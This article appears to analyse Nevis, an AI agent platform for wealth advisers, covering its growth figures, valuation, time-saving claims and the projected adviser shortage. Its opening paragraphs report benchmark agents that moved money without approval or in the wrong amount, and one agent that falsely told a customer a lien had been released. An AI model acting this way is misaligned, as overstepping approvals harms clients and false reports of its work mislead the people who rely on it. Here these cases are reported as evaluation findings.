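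Many of the agents' failures would be familiar in an adviser's back office. On tasks with no further instructions, the agents made the right main decision in 574 attempts but left required actions undone in 173 of them. In one task, they charged a customer twice for the same fees in 27 of 32 attempts. Rupawalla also examined nine tasks that required approval for a payment. In 41 of the 255 attempts where an agent moved money, it had no approval or moved a different amount from the one approved. Grok 4.7 was the only one of the four models that never made this error.

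One case closely resembles the account-opening example. A customer had sold a truck and wanted to keep some of the money for payroll, but hadn't said how much. In one attempt, the agent noted the missing amount but moved the money anyway, offering to change it later. It also told the customer that the bank's claim on the truck "has been released", when it had only asked another department to release it.

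These tasks are harder than most account openings, and the models worked without specialist software. A product with good rules and approvals should do better. Rupawalla also used language models, including some of those being tested, to help write and grade the tasks, though two different graders agreed about 98% of the time on whether an attempt had fully passed.

Models also differ in how their failures are spread across tasks. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports results for 507 business tasks, each repeated twenty times. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on about 58% of single runs and completed 47% of the tasks all twenty times, so its successes came mostly from tasks it could do reliably. Kimi K3 completed 94% of the tasks at least once but only 18% every time. A firm could therefore see Kimi K3 succeed at almost any task in a demonstration, but would often find it unreliable in regular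 use.

### What Nevis discloses about its testing

Burda told Anthropic that Nevis tests models on its own synthetic data sets, which are invented cases that resemble an adviser's daily tasks. This is a reasonable choice because invented cases have known right answers and expose no client's details, though they may be tidier than the records in a real firm's CRM. Burda says Anthropic's models beat the others, but neither he nor Anthropic gives a score or an error rate, and there appear to be no published results elsewhere. In October, Nevis announced more than 100,000 completed tasks, but that figure doesn't show how accurate the software is because Nevis didn't say how many tasks failed or needed correction.

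There also appear to be no published rules on which actions need a person's approval. An adviser at United Capital told Anthropic that after a meeting Nevis has an email ready "to review and send", so at that firm a person decides whether to send it. But The Wealth Mosaic's profile advertises that Nevis can send personalised client emails "automatically". Perhaps each firm chooses its own setting.

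A firm considering such software could ask for much more. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends that a test report cover success across repeated runs, consistency when the same request comes in a different form, compliance with rules, and forbidden actions that the agent attempted and the software blocked. The report should also describe how often errors occur, how serious they are and how well the agent recovers from them. The tester should set minimum results in advance and keep the measures separate, since a high average could hide the fact that the agent repeatedly moves money without permission.

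The firm can also take its own measurements. Steinberg suggests recording the hours spent per account, the days from first meeting to funded account and the share of work that staff have to redo, both before and after adopting the software. The share of redone work would include the rejected "Kate" form but not the wrong split between the children, which might go unnoticed until one of the parents dies.

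## What do Nevis's growth figures show, and do they support the price?

Nevis announced its growth figures with the Series B. Almazora and Stanciuc reported that client assets on the platform rose from $50 billion to $700 billion in 2026 and are now growing by about $75 billion a month. Revenue rose more than 25-fold over the same period, and the company's agents have completed more than 100,000 tasks. Grigera Naón adds that Nevis has roughly 20 customers. Nobody outside the company appears to have publicly checked these figures.

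### Assets on the platform

Nevis doesn't hold or invest client money. Its asset figure apparently counts everything its customers manage, whether or not they use the software for it. Nevis put this most clearly in its December 2025 press release, where it wrote that it supported RIAs that "collectively manage more than $50 billion in client assets". Grigera Naón describes the $700 billion in much the same way. United Capital managed $24 billion at the time of the release, nearly half the total, and would count in full by this method even if only one of its offices had used Nevis.

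The total also goes up when markets rise or when a customer buys another firm, without Nevis selling anything. Focus Financial Partners reported in *Focus Announces Acquisition of EverNest Financial Advisors* that its firms had more than $500 billion in assets on 1 January 2026. By October, Cohen reported more than $570 billion. That increase of about $70 billion at one customer is nearly as much as Nevis says it adds in a month.

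Assets are a poor guide to how many advisers use the software, because advisers manage very different amounts. Tandems, a rival platform that sells to banks and insurers among others, has more than 5,000 advisers but only $80 billion in assets, spread over 2.7 million accounts of about $30,000 each, according to Almazora. That is about $16 million per adviser. Savvy Wealth, an advisory firm that builds its own AI tools, has just over 150 advisers and $9 billion in assets, according to *Savvy Wealth lands $100M to scale AI agents for advisors* (Cohen, 2026). That is about $60 million per adviser. $700 billion in assets would therefore mean about 44,000 advisers at Tandems's ratio, fewer than 12,000 at Savvy's, and possibly far fewer at firms for the very rich.

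For a product that does clerical work, the number of clients matters more than their wealth. One family with $1 billion adds as much to Nevis's asset total as a thousand households with $1 million each, but the thousand households need many more meetings, forms and accounts. Tandems has about a ninth as much in client assets as Nevis, but may well have more people using its software.

### Is Focus in the total?

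Focus Financial Partners is by far the largest customer that Nevis has named. On 15 October 2026 it announced that Nevis "will serve" as its AI platform. Four days later the rollout was still at an early stage, and Focus's chief operating officer didn't tell Cohen how many advisers would get access. Yet Almazora (2026), in *Fintech bytes*, gave the $700 billion figure on the day of Focus's announcement. Neither Nevis nor the reports on the deal say whether that total includes Focus.

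The answer changes what the figure means:

| Part of Focus in the $700 billion | Focus's assets | All other customers | Growth of the others since December |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it, at the October figure | $570 billion | $130 billion | 2.6 times |
| All of it, at the January figure | $500 billion | $200 billion | 4 times |
| Only its main unit, Focus Partners Wealth | $182 billion | $518 billion | about 10 times |
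| None | $0 | $700 billion | 14 times |

Adding up the known customer sizes suggests that Nevis's $700 billion total includes Focus. December's customers had $50 billion, and AlTi, which chose Nevis in May, had $90 billion, according to BriefGlance's *AlTi Deploys AI to Supercharge Its Global UHNW Advisor Network* (2026). (BriefGlance is a weak source, but the figure is simple.) Together they had $140 billion. Adding Focus's January figure brings the sum to $640 billion, which leaves $60 billion for IEQ Capital and the other new customers. Using Focus's October figure instead brings it to $710 billion, slightly more than the total.

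If Focus is left out, the other new customers have to supply $560 billion. Of its 20 or so customers, Nevis has named five besides IEQ: Focus, AlTi, United Capital, Apollon and GC Wealth. The remaining 15 or so firms would have to average $37 billion each, about 50% more than United Capital. Nevis could have such customers, but then it would be odd to name United Capital as one of the three in its October announcement when it had a dozen larger ones to choose from. The case where only Focus Partners Wealth counts is easier to believe, though those 15 firms would still have to average $25 billion.

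Focus most likely makes up 70% to 80% of the $700 billion, and its advisers had probably hardly begun to use the software when Nevis published the figure. The other customers' assets would still have grown between 2.6 and 4 times in under a year, which is good for a company with about 70 staff, but not the 14 times claimed. AlTi alone accounts for more than half of that growth.

The rise from $50 billion to $700 billion averages between $60 billion and $70 billion a month, so the monthly figure of "about $75 billion" could be the same kind of average, perhaps over a slightly shorter period. That average would be misleading if most of the growth came in one jump. Without Focus, the other firms would have added roughly $8 billion to $15 billion a month. To keep adding $75 billion a month, Nevis would need to win three firms the size of United Capital every month.

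If Nevis left Focus out of its total, its record is much more impressive, and the total should pass $1.2 trillion once Nevis adds Focus. A total that large in early 2027 would be good evidence that Nevis had left Focus out.

### Revenue up 25-fold

Revenue is a better measure than assets because customers have to pay it. But Nevis gave no starting figure, and without one the multiple is not very informative. A 25-fold increase could take a company from $100,000 to $2.5 million a year, turning a few paid trials into a small business, or from $2 million to $50 million, making it one of the larger sellers of software to advisers. Nevis was a small company with a narrow product in December 2025, so its starting figure was probably low, which would make a large multiple much easier to reach.

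It also isn't clear what Nevis means by revenue. Software start-ups often quote annual recurring revenue, which is the value of current subscriptions over a full year, and some include contracts that customers have signed but not begun to pay for. If Nevis counts such contracts, the Focus deal could account for much of the rise. If Nevis means money it has already earned, Focus can't have contributed much by October, and the 25-fold growth came mostly from other customers.

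One comparison does speak in the company's favour. Revenue rose 25-fold while assets rose 14-fold, so Nevis now earns at least 1.8 times as much per dollar of client assets as it did in December. Customers may have moved from trials to full contracts, or bought more of the product as it widened. The gain is larger still if the assets include Focus and the revenue doesn't. (Heavy discounts for the first customers would produce the same pattern, though.)

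### 100,000 tasks and 20 customers

Stanciuc gives preparing plans and opening accounts as examples of the tasks. Nevis hasn't defined "task", so a drafted email might count as one, and opening an account might count as one or twelve. United Capital alone has more than 14,000 clients, so 100,000 tasks would be about seven per client even if no other firm had used the agents. Across 20 customers, the total averages about 115 tasks per customer each week from January to late October. That would be impressive if the tasks were completed account openings, but it isn't much if they were emails and meeting notes at firms with hundreds of staff.

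Docupace, an older company that sells back-office software, discloses more than Nevis about what it counts and how often the work goes wrong. Almazora reports that in 2025 Docupace's 440,000 users opened 2.8 million accounts and processed 17 million work items, and that custodians and others rejected only 1.7% of the paperwork as not in good order. Like Nevis's figures, these come from the company itself, but the two sets aren't comparable because Docupace's users do much of the work themselves.

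The customer count, unlike the asset figure, can understate the size of Nevis's business, because Focus counts as one customer despite having 330 locations and 6,300 staff. Twenty customers is therefore not a bad number for a company that sells to large firms, but it leaves Nevis exposed. If Focus ends up paying in proportion to its assets, most of Nevis's revenue could depend on Focus renewing its contract.

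### A ceiling on revenue

Nevis doesn't disclose its revenue, but the assets its customers manage give a rough upper limit. At a 1% fee, firms that manage $700 billion collect $7 billion a year. Most advisers spend 2% to 5% of their revenue on technology, according to research by Kitces's firm in the June 2026 issue of *Latest News in Financial #AdvisorTech*. At that rate, Nevis's customers would spend $140 million to $350 million a year on all their technology.

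That range rests on assumptions that favor Nevis. Large firms often charge less than 1%, because the percentage usually falls as a client's account grows, and several of Nevis's customers serve very rich families. At an average fee of 0.5%, the range halves to $70 million to $175 million. Firms also have to buy their CRM, planning software and portfolio system from the same budget. And if Focus makes up $500 billion of the assets but isn't paying much yet, only the other $200 billion matters for revenue today. At a 1% fee, the firms managing that $200 billion spend a combined $40 million to $100 million on technology.

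A firm could exceed its usual technology budget if the software let it hire fewer people. The January 2026 issue of *Latest News in Financial #AdvisorTech* considers a staff saving of about 5% of a firm's revenue. Across $7 billion of fees, that would be $350 million, which might add an amount equal to the top of the technology range. Nevis could charge only part of that saving, since a firm would have no reason to buy software that cost as much as it saved.

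### What $500 million implies

Investors often compare young software companies by the revenue multiple, which is the valuation divided by a year's revenue. The table shows the revenue that each multiple implies if the unconfirmed $500 million valuation is right. It also shows the starting revenue that 25-fold growth would imply, and the number of advisers Nevis would need at two prices.

| Multiple | Revenue now | Revenue before 25-fold growth | Share of customers' technology spending, at a 1% fee | Advisers needed at $1,440 a year | Advisers needed at $10,000 a year |
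|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $50 million | $2 million | 14–36% | 34,700 | 5,000 |
| 20 | $25 million | $1 million | 7–18% | 17,400 | 2,500 |
| 60 | $8.3 million | $330,000 | 2–6% | 5,800 | 830 |

Nevis's prices are not public, so the two prices used here are based on other products. Cohen reported an estimate by Steinberg, the consultant, that licences for Anthropic's Claude for Financial Advisors would cost a ten-adviser firm $8,400 to $14,400 a year. The lower price, $1,440 per adviser, is the top of that range divided by ten. The higher price, $10,000 per adviser, is the bottom of the $10,000 to $20,000 range in the June column for a full portfolio system such as Orion or Black Diamond. If Nevis can charge the higher price, a few thousand advisers are enough to support its valuation even at the lowest multiple. At the lower price, it would need more advisers than its customers are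 likely to have.

Investors in this business have already paid a multiple as high as the one in the row for 60. FINNY, which sells software that finds potential clients for advisers, raised money at a valuation of $150 million. The January column estimated its revenue from 400 firms at $6,000 a year each, or $2.4 million, which makes the valuation 62.5 times revenue. At the same multiple, Nevis would have revenue of $8 million. FINNY also charges some larger firms a success fee, so its revenue may be higher and its multiple lower.

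FINNY is a fair comparison because it is also a young company that sells subscriptions to advisory firms, but its multiple gives Nevis's price little support. The column called that multiple "eye-popping" and doubted that FINNY could grow enough to justify it, because only about 5% of advisers approach strangers for business and FINNY would need to sell to far more firms than that. Nevis has a wider potential market, since practically every advisory firm opens accounts and writes up meetings.

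Savvy Wealth is a much worse comparison because it owns an RIA, though it raised money only weeks earlier and also talks about AI agents. Investors valued it at $600 million when it was on pace for more than $100 million in revenue, or about six times revenue. At that multiple, Nevis would need $83 million in revenue to justify its valuation. But Savvy's revenue is about 1.1% of its client assets, roughly what clients pay for advice, and it has to pay more than 150 advisers out of it. A software company with the same revenue would normally keep far more of it, and so be worth more.

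Comparing the two by client assets is even less useful, because Savvy collects the client's whole fee while Nevis gets a share of what other firms spend on software. Savvy's valuation is about $67 for every $1,000 its clients have invested and Nevis's is about $0.71, but that difference doesn't make Nevis a bargain.

According to the January column, the Series A valuation was post-money. Revenue has since grown about ten times as much as the valuation, so the revenue multiple was about ten times higher then. If it is 20 today, the Series A investors paid around 200 times revenue. They were plainly paying for the founders and the growth they expected, and part of the growth in 2026 was already in the Series A price. The 25-fold rise is therefore weak evidence that $500 million is cheap.

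If Focus isn't paying much yet, Nevis is probably near the bottom of the table. Revenue of $25 million would be between a quarter and nearly two-thirds of everything the other customers spend on technology, which is hard to believe for a program that runs on top of their other software. Revenue of $8.3 million would be 8% to 21%, which is high but possible. If revenue is that low, the new investors paid roughly 60 times current revenue, or more, and much of that price rests on the expectation that Focus will roll the software out widely and pay for it. EQT and Schwab presumably saw the accounts and the contract before they invested, so they may have had good grounds for that expectation.

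The investors need more than Focus to make a profit, however. If they want Nevis to be worth five times as much, $2.5 billion, and a buyer by then will pay ten times revenue, Nevis would need revenue of $250 million a year. That is between 70% and 180% of what all its present customers, including Focus, spend on technology, assuming a 1% fee. Nevis would have to win many more firms or be paid from the money its customers now spend on wages. The January column cast doubt on the second option, saying that cutting overheads might be a multimillion-dollar opportunity but was unlikely to be a billion-dollar one.

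## How much time does the software save advisers?

According to Almazora, Nevis estimates that advisers using its platform save up to 10 hours a week, hold 30% more meetings with prospective clients and can open accounts in days instead of weeks. Nevis doesn't appear to have published how many advisers it looked at, over what period, or what it compared them with.

The first claim is hard to use because "up to" would still be true if one adviser in a hundred saved 10 hours and the other 99 saved one hour each. Nevis has given an average before, but only as a forecast. Anthropic's customer story displays a saving of more than five hours a week as a result, but further down, Nevis "expects" the average adviser to save that much. The published figure has therefore gone from a forecast average of more than five hours to a maximum of ten, which doesn't necessarily mean that the software now saves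 more time.

According to the same page, advisers should eventually be able to go from 100 clients to more than 200. Saving five hours a week wouldn't be enough for that. Mark Tenenbaum, who directs research at Kitces's firm, reports that the typical team spends 21 hours a year on each established client. An adviser who saves five hours in each of 48 working weeks has 240 extra hours, enough for about 11 more clients. Saving ten hours a week would be enough for about 23. To double the number of clients, the whole team would have to spend about half as long on each one, and some of that time is spent in conversation.

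The figure for meetings with prospective clients has no baseline. An increase from ten meetings a quarter to thirteen would fit it, but the software might not be the cause. For example, the firm might have started advertising in the month it installed Nevis. Nevis describes its customers as some of the fastest-growing wealth management firms in the US, so their advisers would probably have met more prospects anyway.

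Opening accounts in days is good for clients, but it doesn't show how much work advisers save. An application that takes the office only ninety minutes of work can still take three weeks, because the office has to wait for a signature, a missing document or the custodian. Software that asks for the signature on the first day shortens the wait but may save the adviser almost no time. Some of the improvement may also come from the custodians, since Schwab has been moving account opening away from paper.

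### Do advisers spend 80% of their time on administration?

Swan told Grigera Naón that advisers could spend up to 80% of their day on administrative work. Anthropic's page gives the same figure as an estimate but doesn't attribute it to anyone.

The 80% figure may well come from a misreading of Kitces's own surveys, which have found that advisers spend about 20% of their time in client meetings. Counting everything else as administration gives 80%. An undated Financial Advisor IQ article, *Advisors Spend Less Than 20% of Their Time Meeting Clients, Study Claims*, shows how easily this happens. It reports a survey of over 1,000 advisers who spent less than a fifth of their time in client meetings, then quotes Kitces on what would follow "if 80%" of their time went on back-office and administrative tasks.

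But advisers spend much of the remaining time on work that clients pay for, such as working out whether a couple can retire at 62, rather than on paperwork. In their January column on Nevis, reprinted in InvestmentNews, Henry-Moreland and Kitces list preparing for meetings, writing financial plans, researching and managing investments, marketing and client service, as well as general administration such as scheduling and bookkeeping.

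A survey from outside Kitces's firm supports the same conclusion. SmartAsset, which sells marketing services to advisers, cites a 2024 survey by the investment manager Natixis in which advisers spent 23% of their time meeting clients, 20% managing clients and 16% managing investments. That leaves 41% for everything else. If "managing clients" is all paperwork, which is unlikely, the total rises to 61%. It gets close to 80% only if managing investments also counts as administration.

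A Nevis customer provides a more believable number. Michael Dodds, president of Dodds Wealth, told Anthropic that each of his advisers spends one to two hours a day entering data into the CRM. That is 5 to 10 hours a week, or 13% to 25% of a 40-hour week. To save an adviser 10 hours a week, Nevis would have to eliminate all of that work for someone at the top of the range, or save time on other tasks too. Dodds added that each member of his operations team spends two to three hours a day entering the same information on the custodian's platform. For a team of three, that would be 30 to 45 hours a week, about one full-time job, so a firm like his could save more time in operations than among its advisers.

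The 20% figure for client meetings is approximate. Tenenbaum gives 17% for the typical senior adviser and 24% for teams that bring in more than $1 million a year per adviser. The data come from a 2024 survey of 621 practising advisers, according to RightCapital's *Key Takeaways from the March 2025 Kitces Report* (2025). The advisers reported their own hours, and people often misjudge how they spend their time. But an error of a few percentage points wouldn't make the 80% claim correct.

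### What ten free hours would buy

Henry-Moreland and Kitces doubt that software like Nevis frees as much time as it seems to. An adviser who gives a task to a program spends part of the saved time operating the program and part checking the result. With a notetaker, the adviser no longer writes up the meeting, but must still compare the summary, the email and the task list with what people actually said. Checking these may be less annoying than taking notes, but not much quicker.

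They also argue that small time savings aren't enough to add another meeting. A two-hour meeting also requires preparation and follow-up, so an adviser needs five to six free hours a week to add one weekly meeting. The table applies their estimate to an adviser who now spends 17% of a 40-hour week, or 6.8 hours, in client meetings.

| Hours saved per week | Extra two-hour meetings per week | Share of the week then spent in meetings |
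|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.4–0.5 | 19–20% |
| 5 | 0.8–1 | 21–22% |
| 10 | 1.7–2 | 25–27% |

Ten hours would therefore pay for nearly two more meetings a week and take a typical adviser past the 24% that Tenenbaum found in the $1 million group. If 10 hours were the usual saving after all the checking, the objection would fail on its authors' own numbers. (It wouldn't follow that revenue would reach $1 million. Advisers with richer clients may hold more meetings because those clients need them, and extra meetings with poorer clients wouldn't bring in as much.)

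Henry-Moreland and Kitces have since become more positive about notetakers. In August, they wrote in InvestmentNews' *Hadrius and Greenboard raise series A funds* (2026) that notes, summary emails, follow-up tasks and preparation take about an hour for every two-hour meeting, and that a notetaker can cut this to about 15 minutes. At that rate, an adviser with 6.8 hours of meetings a week would save about two and a half hours. That is useful, but Nevis would have to save another seven and a half hours in other work to reach its top figure.

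A notetaker alone could save 10 hours a week only for an adviser with about 13 two-hour meetings. Advisers may have such weeks when they see all their clients for annual reviews. Participants in a pilot at Equitable Advisors reported saving 10 or more hours a week during heavy client periods, according to InvestmentNews' *Zocks, Jump expand advisor reach with new enterprise integrations*. Nevis's "up to" figure could likewise apply only to such periods.

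### Would an assistant help more?

Henry-Moreland and Kitces recommend that advisers who want more time with clients hire someone. Much of their evidence comes from Kitces Research's *The Technology That Independent Financial Advisors Actually Use And Like* (2025), which scored firms on how many functions they supported with technology, how well their programs worked together, and how deliberately they trained staff and planned purchases. The study found no statistically detectable difference in revenue per adviser or per employee between the lowest- and highest-scoring firms. The ratio of support staff to advisers mattered most, and the study credits investment in support teams with raising productivity by as much as three to four times.

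The survey ran in March and April 2025 and was open only to about 60,000 email addresses that already had accounts on Kitces's website, which stopped software companies from sending their customers to vote. Nearly 1,400 people started the 40-minute questionnaire, and 703 gave usable answers, only about 1% of the addresses. People who read a website on running an advice business may also not be typical advisers. About 59% worked exclusively with an RIA, a higher share than in the industry as a whole, according to the study.

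The study measured revenue rather than hours, which limits its value as evidence against Nevis. It would show no gain for an adviser who saved five hours a week and went home earlier, or who used the time to give existing clients better advice. Nearly eight in ten respondents said the most important role of technology was to improve the advice or the client's experience. The survey also took place before Nevis's agents were on the market.

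Successful firms can afford more assistants, so some of the link between staff and revenue probably exists because higher revenue leads to hiring. Tenenbaum's figures on meeting time also show a smaller gain than three- or fourfold. Advisers working alone spend 10% of their week in client meetings. Those with one colleague spend 15%, and those in a team of three, with an associate adviser and a client service associate, spend 20%. In a 40-hour week, each additional employee goes with about two more hours of meetings.

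By the arithmetic in the table, 10 saved hours would give the adviser 3.3 to 4 more hours of meetings, about as much as both hires together. This doesn't mean the software could replace the hires, since employees do far more than free up meeting time. Still, it would be remarkable for software to add as much meeting time as two full-time employees, so 10 hours is probably well above the usual saving.

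Kitces's job at Focus Partners Wealth, a Nevis customer, might make him kinder to Nevis, but he also co-founded New Planner Recruiting, which gives him a reason to favour hiring. His sceptical column appeared about nine months before Focus announced that it would use Nevis.

### Does an agent count as an assistant?

The January column described a product that mostly helped with meetings. Nevis could reply that its agents now finish tasks. Swan makes roughly this claim in a post that Cohen quotes, where he says the agents at Focus will "complete work end-to-end". Using them would then be more like delegating to a good assistant than using a faster tool, and an adviser doesn't reread every form a good assistant fills in.

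The comparison is only partly fair, because an assistant who isn't sure how to split money between two children will usually ask, whereas agents in simulated offices and banks have often gone ahead without the approval or information they needed. For now, people still check the work of such products. InvestmentNews' *Jump expands AI platform with end-to-end client onboarding tools* reports that advisers can review and approve account applications before Jump submits them. At least one adviser at United Capital also reviews and approves Nevis's draft emails before they are sent.

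The time saved after checking depends mainly on how often the agent is wrong. Suppose an employee needs 40 minutes to complete an application by hand, 10 minutes to check one the agent has prepared, and 60 minutes to fix a faulty one. If each application takes twelve steps and the agent is 99% reliable at each, about 11% of applications will be faulty and the firm will save about 23 minutes per application. At 95% reliability per step, 46% will be faulty and the firm will save about two minutes. If half are faulty, it will save nothing. Skipping the check would save more time at either level of reliability, but the errors would go to the custodian or the client.

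In a firm with support staff, the staff fill in most of the forms, so an agent that does this saves their time more than the adviser's. Henry-Moreland and Kitces note that when robo-adviser technology automated trading, rebalancing and account opening, it mostly saved time for support staff, who had often been doing that work. They expect tools like Nevis to do the same, letting a firm serve more clients before it has to hire again.

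Focus is starting with account opening and onboarding, so it too will probably save staff hours first. An adviser who works alone would get the whole benefit but would also have to do all the checking.

### The pilot at Focus

Focus has already tested a product of this kind, the AI notetaker Jump. It ran an eight-week pilot with 40 advisers and two competing vendors before choosing Jump. In an internal survey afterwards, advisers reported that Jump cut the time they spent preparing for and documenting meetings, taking notes and managing follow-up tasks by 70%, according to InvestmentNews' *Focus Financial rolls out Jump AI to 800 advisors after pilot* (2026). Focus then began giving Jump to 800 advisers.

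The 70% saving applies only to one kind of work rather than the whole working week. If those tasks take an hour per two-hour meeting, as Henry-Moreland and Kitces estimate, Jump would reduce them to 18 minutes, close to their figure of "15 minutes or so". This would save the typical adviser about 2.4 hours a week. The agreement is mildly reassuring, although Kitces works for part of Focus and may have known about the pilot.

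The pilot is still weak evidence. Focus didn't say how many of the 40 advisers used Jump, though an equal split between the vendors would mean 20. The published description doesn't mention anyone timing the work before or during the trial, or a group that carried on without AI. The advisers may have compared a new tool they liked with an unpleasant memory of writing notes. Eight weeks is also too short to show whether they would check the summaries as carefully after six months. And the time saved on meeting notes is a poor guide to how long an agent takes to open an account.

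### What controlled studies have found

A controlled study compares people who have the software with similar people who don't, ideally after assigning them at random. Only one of the studies below includes financial advisers, and all of them tested older AI tools than Nevis's current agents. But they are much better than a customer survey at separating the software's effect from what would have happened anyway.

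*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), by Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, is the largest trial of AI in ordinary office work, covering 7,137 workers at 66 firms over six months. The researchers gave a randomly chosen group access to Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant built into the programs the workers already used for email, meetings and documents. In the second half of the trial, those who used it spent two fewer hours a week on email and did less work outside normal hours. The researchers found no change in the amount or mix of tasks people did. Some of the researchers work for Microsoft, though the results were not especially favorable to Copilot. Two hours a week is a real gain, but it apparently didn't lead to more output of the kind Nevis promises.

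AI scribes, which listen to a doctor's consultation and draft the medical note, are very close to an adviser's notetaker. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 doctors in 14 specialties to one of two scribes or to a control group. One scribe cut the time doctors spent on notes by 9.5% compared with the control group. The other cut it by 1.7%, which was statistically indistinguishable from no effect. Doctors used the scribes in only about a third of their consultations. If all of the better scribe's saving came from those consultations, it cut note-writing time in them by roughly a third, still less than half of the 70% in Focus's survey.

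People can also misjudge how much time AI saves them. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation METR, had 16 experienced software developers complete 246 tasks, randomly allowing or forbidding AI on each one. The developers took 19% longer with AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. METR has since reported signs that newer tools do speed developers up, so the 19% figure is out of date. The developers' misjudgment still matters for the Jump pilot, because Focus relied on what its advisers believed.

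In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, including financial advisers, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. The study wasn't a randomised trial. Users of AI chatbots reported saving an average of about 3% of their working time, or a little over an hour in a 40-hour week, and the study found no significant effect on their earnings or recorded hours. A general chatbot can't fill in a custodian's forms, so software connected to a firm's systems should be able to save more time.

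Based on these results and the estimates for notetakers, a reasonable guess is that an adviser who uses the meeting features regularly saves two or three hours a week. An agent that reliably handled whole tasks could save considerably more, especially for staff, but the studies of Copilot and the medical scribes didn't test that kind of software, and Nevis hasn't published comparable data.

### What a firm should measure

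A firm that buys Nevis can take its own measurements instead of relying on these numbers. Steinberg suggests recording the hours, days and rework for each account before and after adopting the software. He also told Cohen that a firm should state in advance the gain it expects, which makes it harder to declare success regardless of the result.

The hours should include time spent checking the agent's work, correcting it and learning to use it. Jay Coulter, who runs the advisory firm Titleist Asset Management, told Cohen that the licence is the smallest cost of such tools, and that the real costs are data integrity, oversight and training. The firm should record advisers' and employees' hours separately, since saving the operations team time won't give advisers time for more meetings. It can count meetings from advisers' calendars rather than rely on people's memories, and count those with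 existing clients and prospects separately.

A before-and-after comparison can still mislead, because the custodian may improve its website in the same month. A better method is to give the software to a random half of the teams first and to the rest later. Both halves then benefit from the new website, so the difference between them shows how much time Nevis saved.

The test also has to be long enough. Suppose an account takes four hours on average, with a standard deviation of two hours. To have an 80% chance of detecting a saving of one hour per account, the firm would need about 63 accounts in each half, or 126 in total. A firm that opens 200 accounts a year would need between seven and eight months to reach that total, and an eight-week pilot would cover only about 31. Focus, with 330 locations, could finish the test much sooner.

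## Is there a shortage of advisers, and could software fill it?

Grigera Naón's article in Fortune presents Nevis as an answer to a coming shortage of financial advisers. Its figures come from the consulting firm McKinsey, which estimated in 2025 that about 110,000 American advisers, 38% of the total, would retire within a decade, and that the industry would be short of roughly 100,000 advisers by 2034. On McKinsey's own assumptions, most of that shortage would not result from the retirements.

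### Where the 100,000 comes from

McKinsey's *The looming advisor shortage in US wealth management* projects that client relationships with human advisers will rise from 53 million in 2024 to between 67 and 71 million by 2034. The main reasons are that the number of households with at least $500,000 to invest is growing by 4% to 5% a year, and that more clients want help with taxes and estates as well as investments. McKinsey expects the number of advisers to fall by only 0.2% a year, since recruits will replace most of those who retire. It assumes that each adviser will serve as many clients as in 2024.

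Most of McKinsey's percentages imply about 300,000 advisers today, serving 53 million relationships, or 177 each. By 2034 there would be 294,000 advisers, but serving 69 million relationships (the middle of the range) at the same rate would take 391,000, a shortage of 97,000. If demand stayed at 53 million, the shortage would be about 6,000, so forecast growth in demand accounts for more than nine-tenths of the 97,000.

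Relationships grew by 1.8% a year from 2015 to 2024, slower than the 2.4% to 3% a year implied by McKinsey's range. At 1.8%, the shortage in 2034 would be about 65,000 advisers.

Grigera Naón also mentions inherited wealth as a source of demand. Cerulli Associates' *Cerulli Anticipates $124 Trillion in Wealth Will Transfer Through 2048* (2024) projects that $105 trillion will go to heirs and $18 trillion to charity. But Generation X and millennials will receive only $22 trillion of their $85 trillion in the first ten years, so about three-quarters will arrive after McKinsey's forecast ends. More than half of the total will come from the richest 2% of households, many of which presumably have advisers already. Inheritance can create clients, for example when three children split one estate, but it mostly changes whose money an adviser manages. Inheritance is a bigger worry for firms whose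 clients' children have never met the adviser.

### Forecasts that disagree

Cerulli Associates' *The Financial Advisor Industry Has a Headcount Problem* (2024) reported that 109,093 advisers, or 37.5%, planned to retire within ten years. McKinsey's figure is so close that it probably comes from the same source, so the two shouldn't count as separate evidence.

Plans to retire have also been a poor guide before. In 2013 Cerulli predicted that the number of advisers would drop from just over 300,000 to 280,000 within four years. Five years later, Kitces pointed out that Cerulli's own count had risen to about 311,000. He argued that advisers with 30 years' experience earn almost $400,000 a year on average, often at a relaxed pace, and have little reason to stop at 65. He also thought the forecast left out people who switch to the profession from law or accounting. If a third of the 110,000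 stayed on past 2034, the shortage would shrink to about 60,000.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics doesn't forecast a shortage of advisers. In August 2026 it projected 303,500 adviser jobs in 2035, up 1% from 299,400 in 2025, with about 17,100 openings a year, mostly to replace people who leave. The Bureau's explanation for the slow growth is demand, which it thinks AI tools for financial advice "may moderate", rather than difficulty finding recruits.

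The Bureau of Labor Statistics had projected growth of 17.1% from 2023 to 2033, to 375,900 jobs, according to InvestmentNews' *AI results in job cuts at firms* (2026). The bureau's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* describes the uncertainty about AI as very high and warns that the projections aren't meant as forecasts. The drop in projected growth from 17% to 1% in two years is a good reason to be cautious about any ten-year estimate, including McKinsey's.

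### What it would take to close the gap

Assuming McKinsey is right about demand, the table shows how the shortage shrinks as each adviser serves more clients, and how much of a 40-hour week every adviser would have to save to do so.

| Rise in productivity | Hours saved per adviser per week | Relationships per adviser | Shortage in 2034 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 177 | 97,000 |
| 5% | 1.9 | 186 | 78,000 |
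| 10% | 3.6 | 194 | 61,000 |
| 20% | 6.7 | 212 | 31,000 |
| 33% | 9.9 | 235 | None |

To close the gap entirely, each adviser would need to take on about 58 more relationships, or between 51 and 65 across McKinsey's range of demand. Every adviser in the country would have to save almost exactly ten hours a week, Nevis's stated maximum, and spend all of it on new clients. The table's estimates are also optimistic because they assume that each new client takes less time too. For an adviser with 100 clients, the table implies 33 more, ten more than the previous section's estimate for the same saving.

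A saving of two or three hours a week seems realistic for the meeting features. If every adviser saved that much time, the shortage would fall by 20,000 to 29,000 advisers, which would help but leave most of the gap unfilled.

McKinsey expects software to fill only part of the shortage. It thinks productivity could rise by 10% to 20%, with generative AI saving 6% to 12% of advisers' time and the rest coming from teamwork, central marketing and better ordinary software. Firms would still need to add a net 30,000 to 80,000 advisers over ten years, compared with 8,000 in the last ten.

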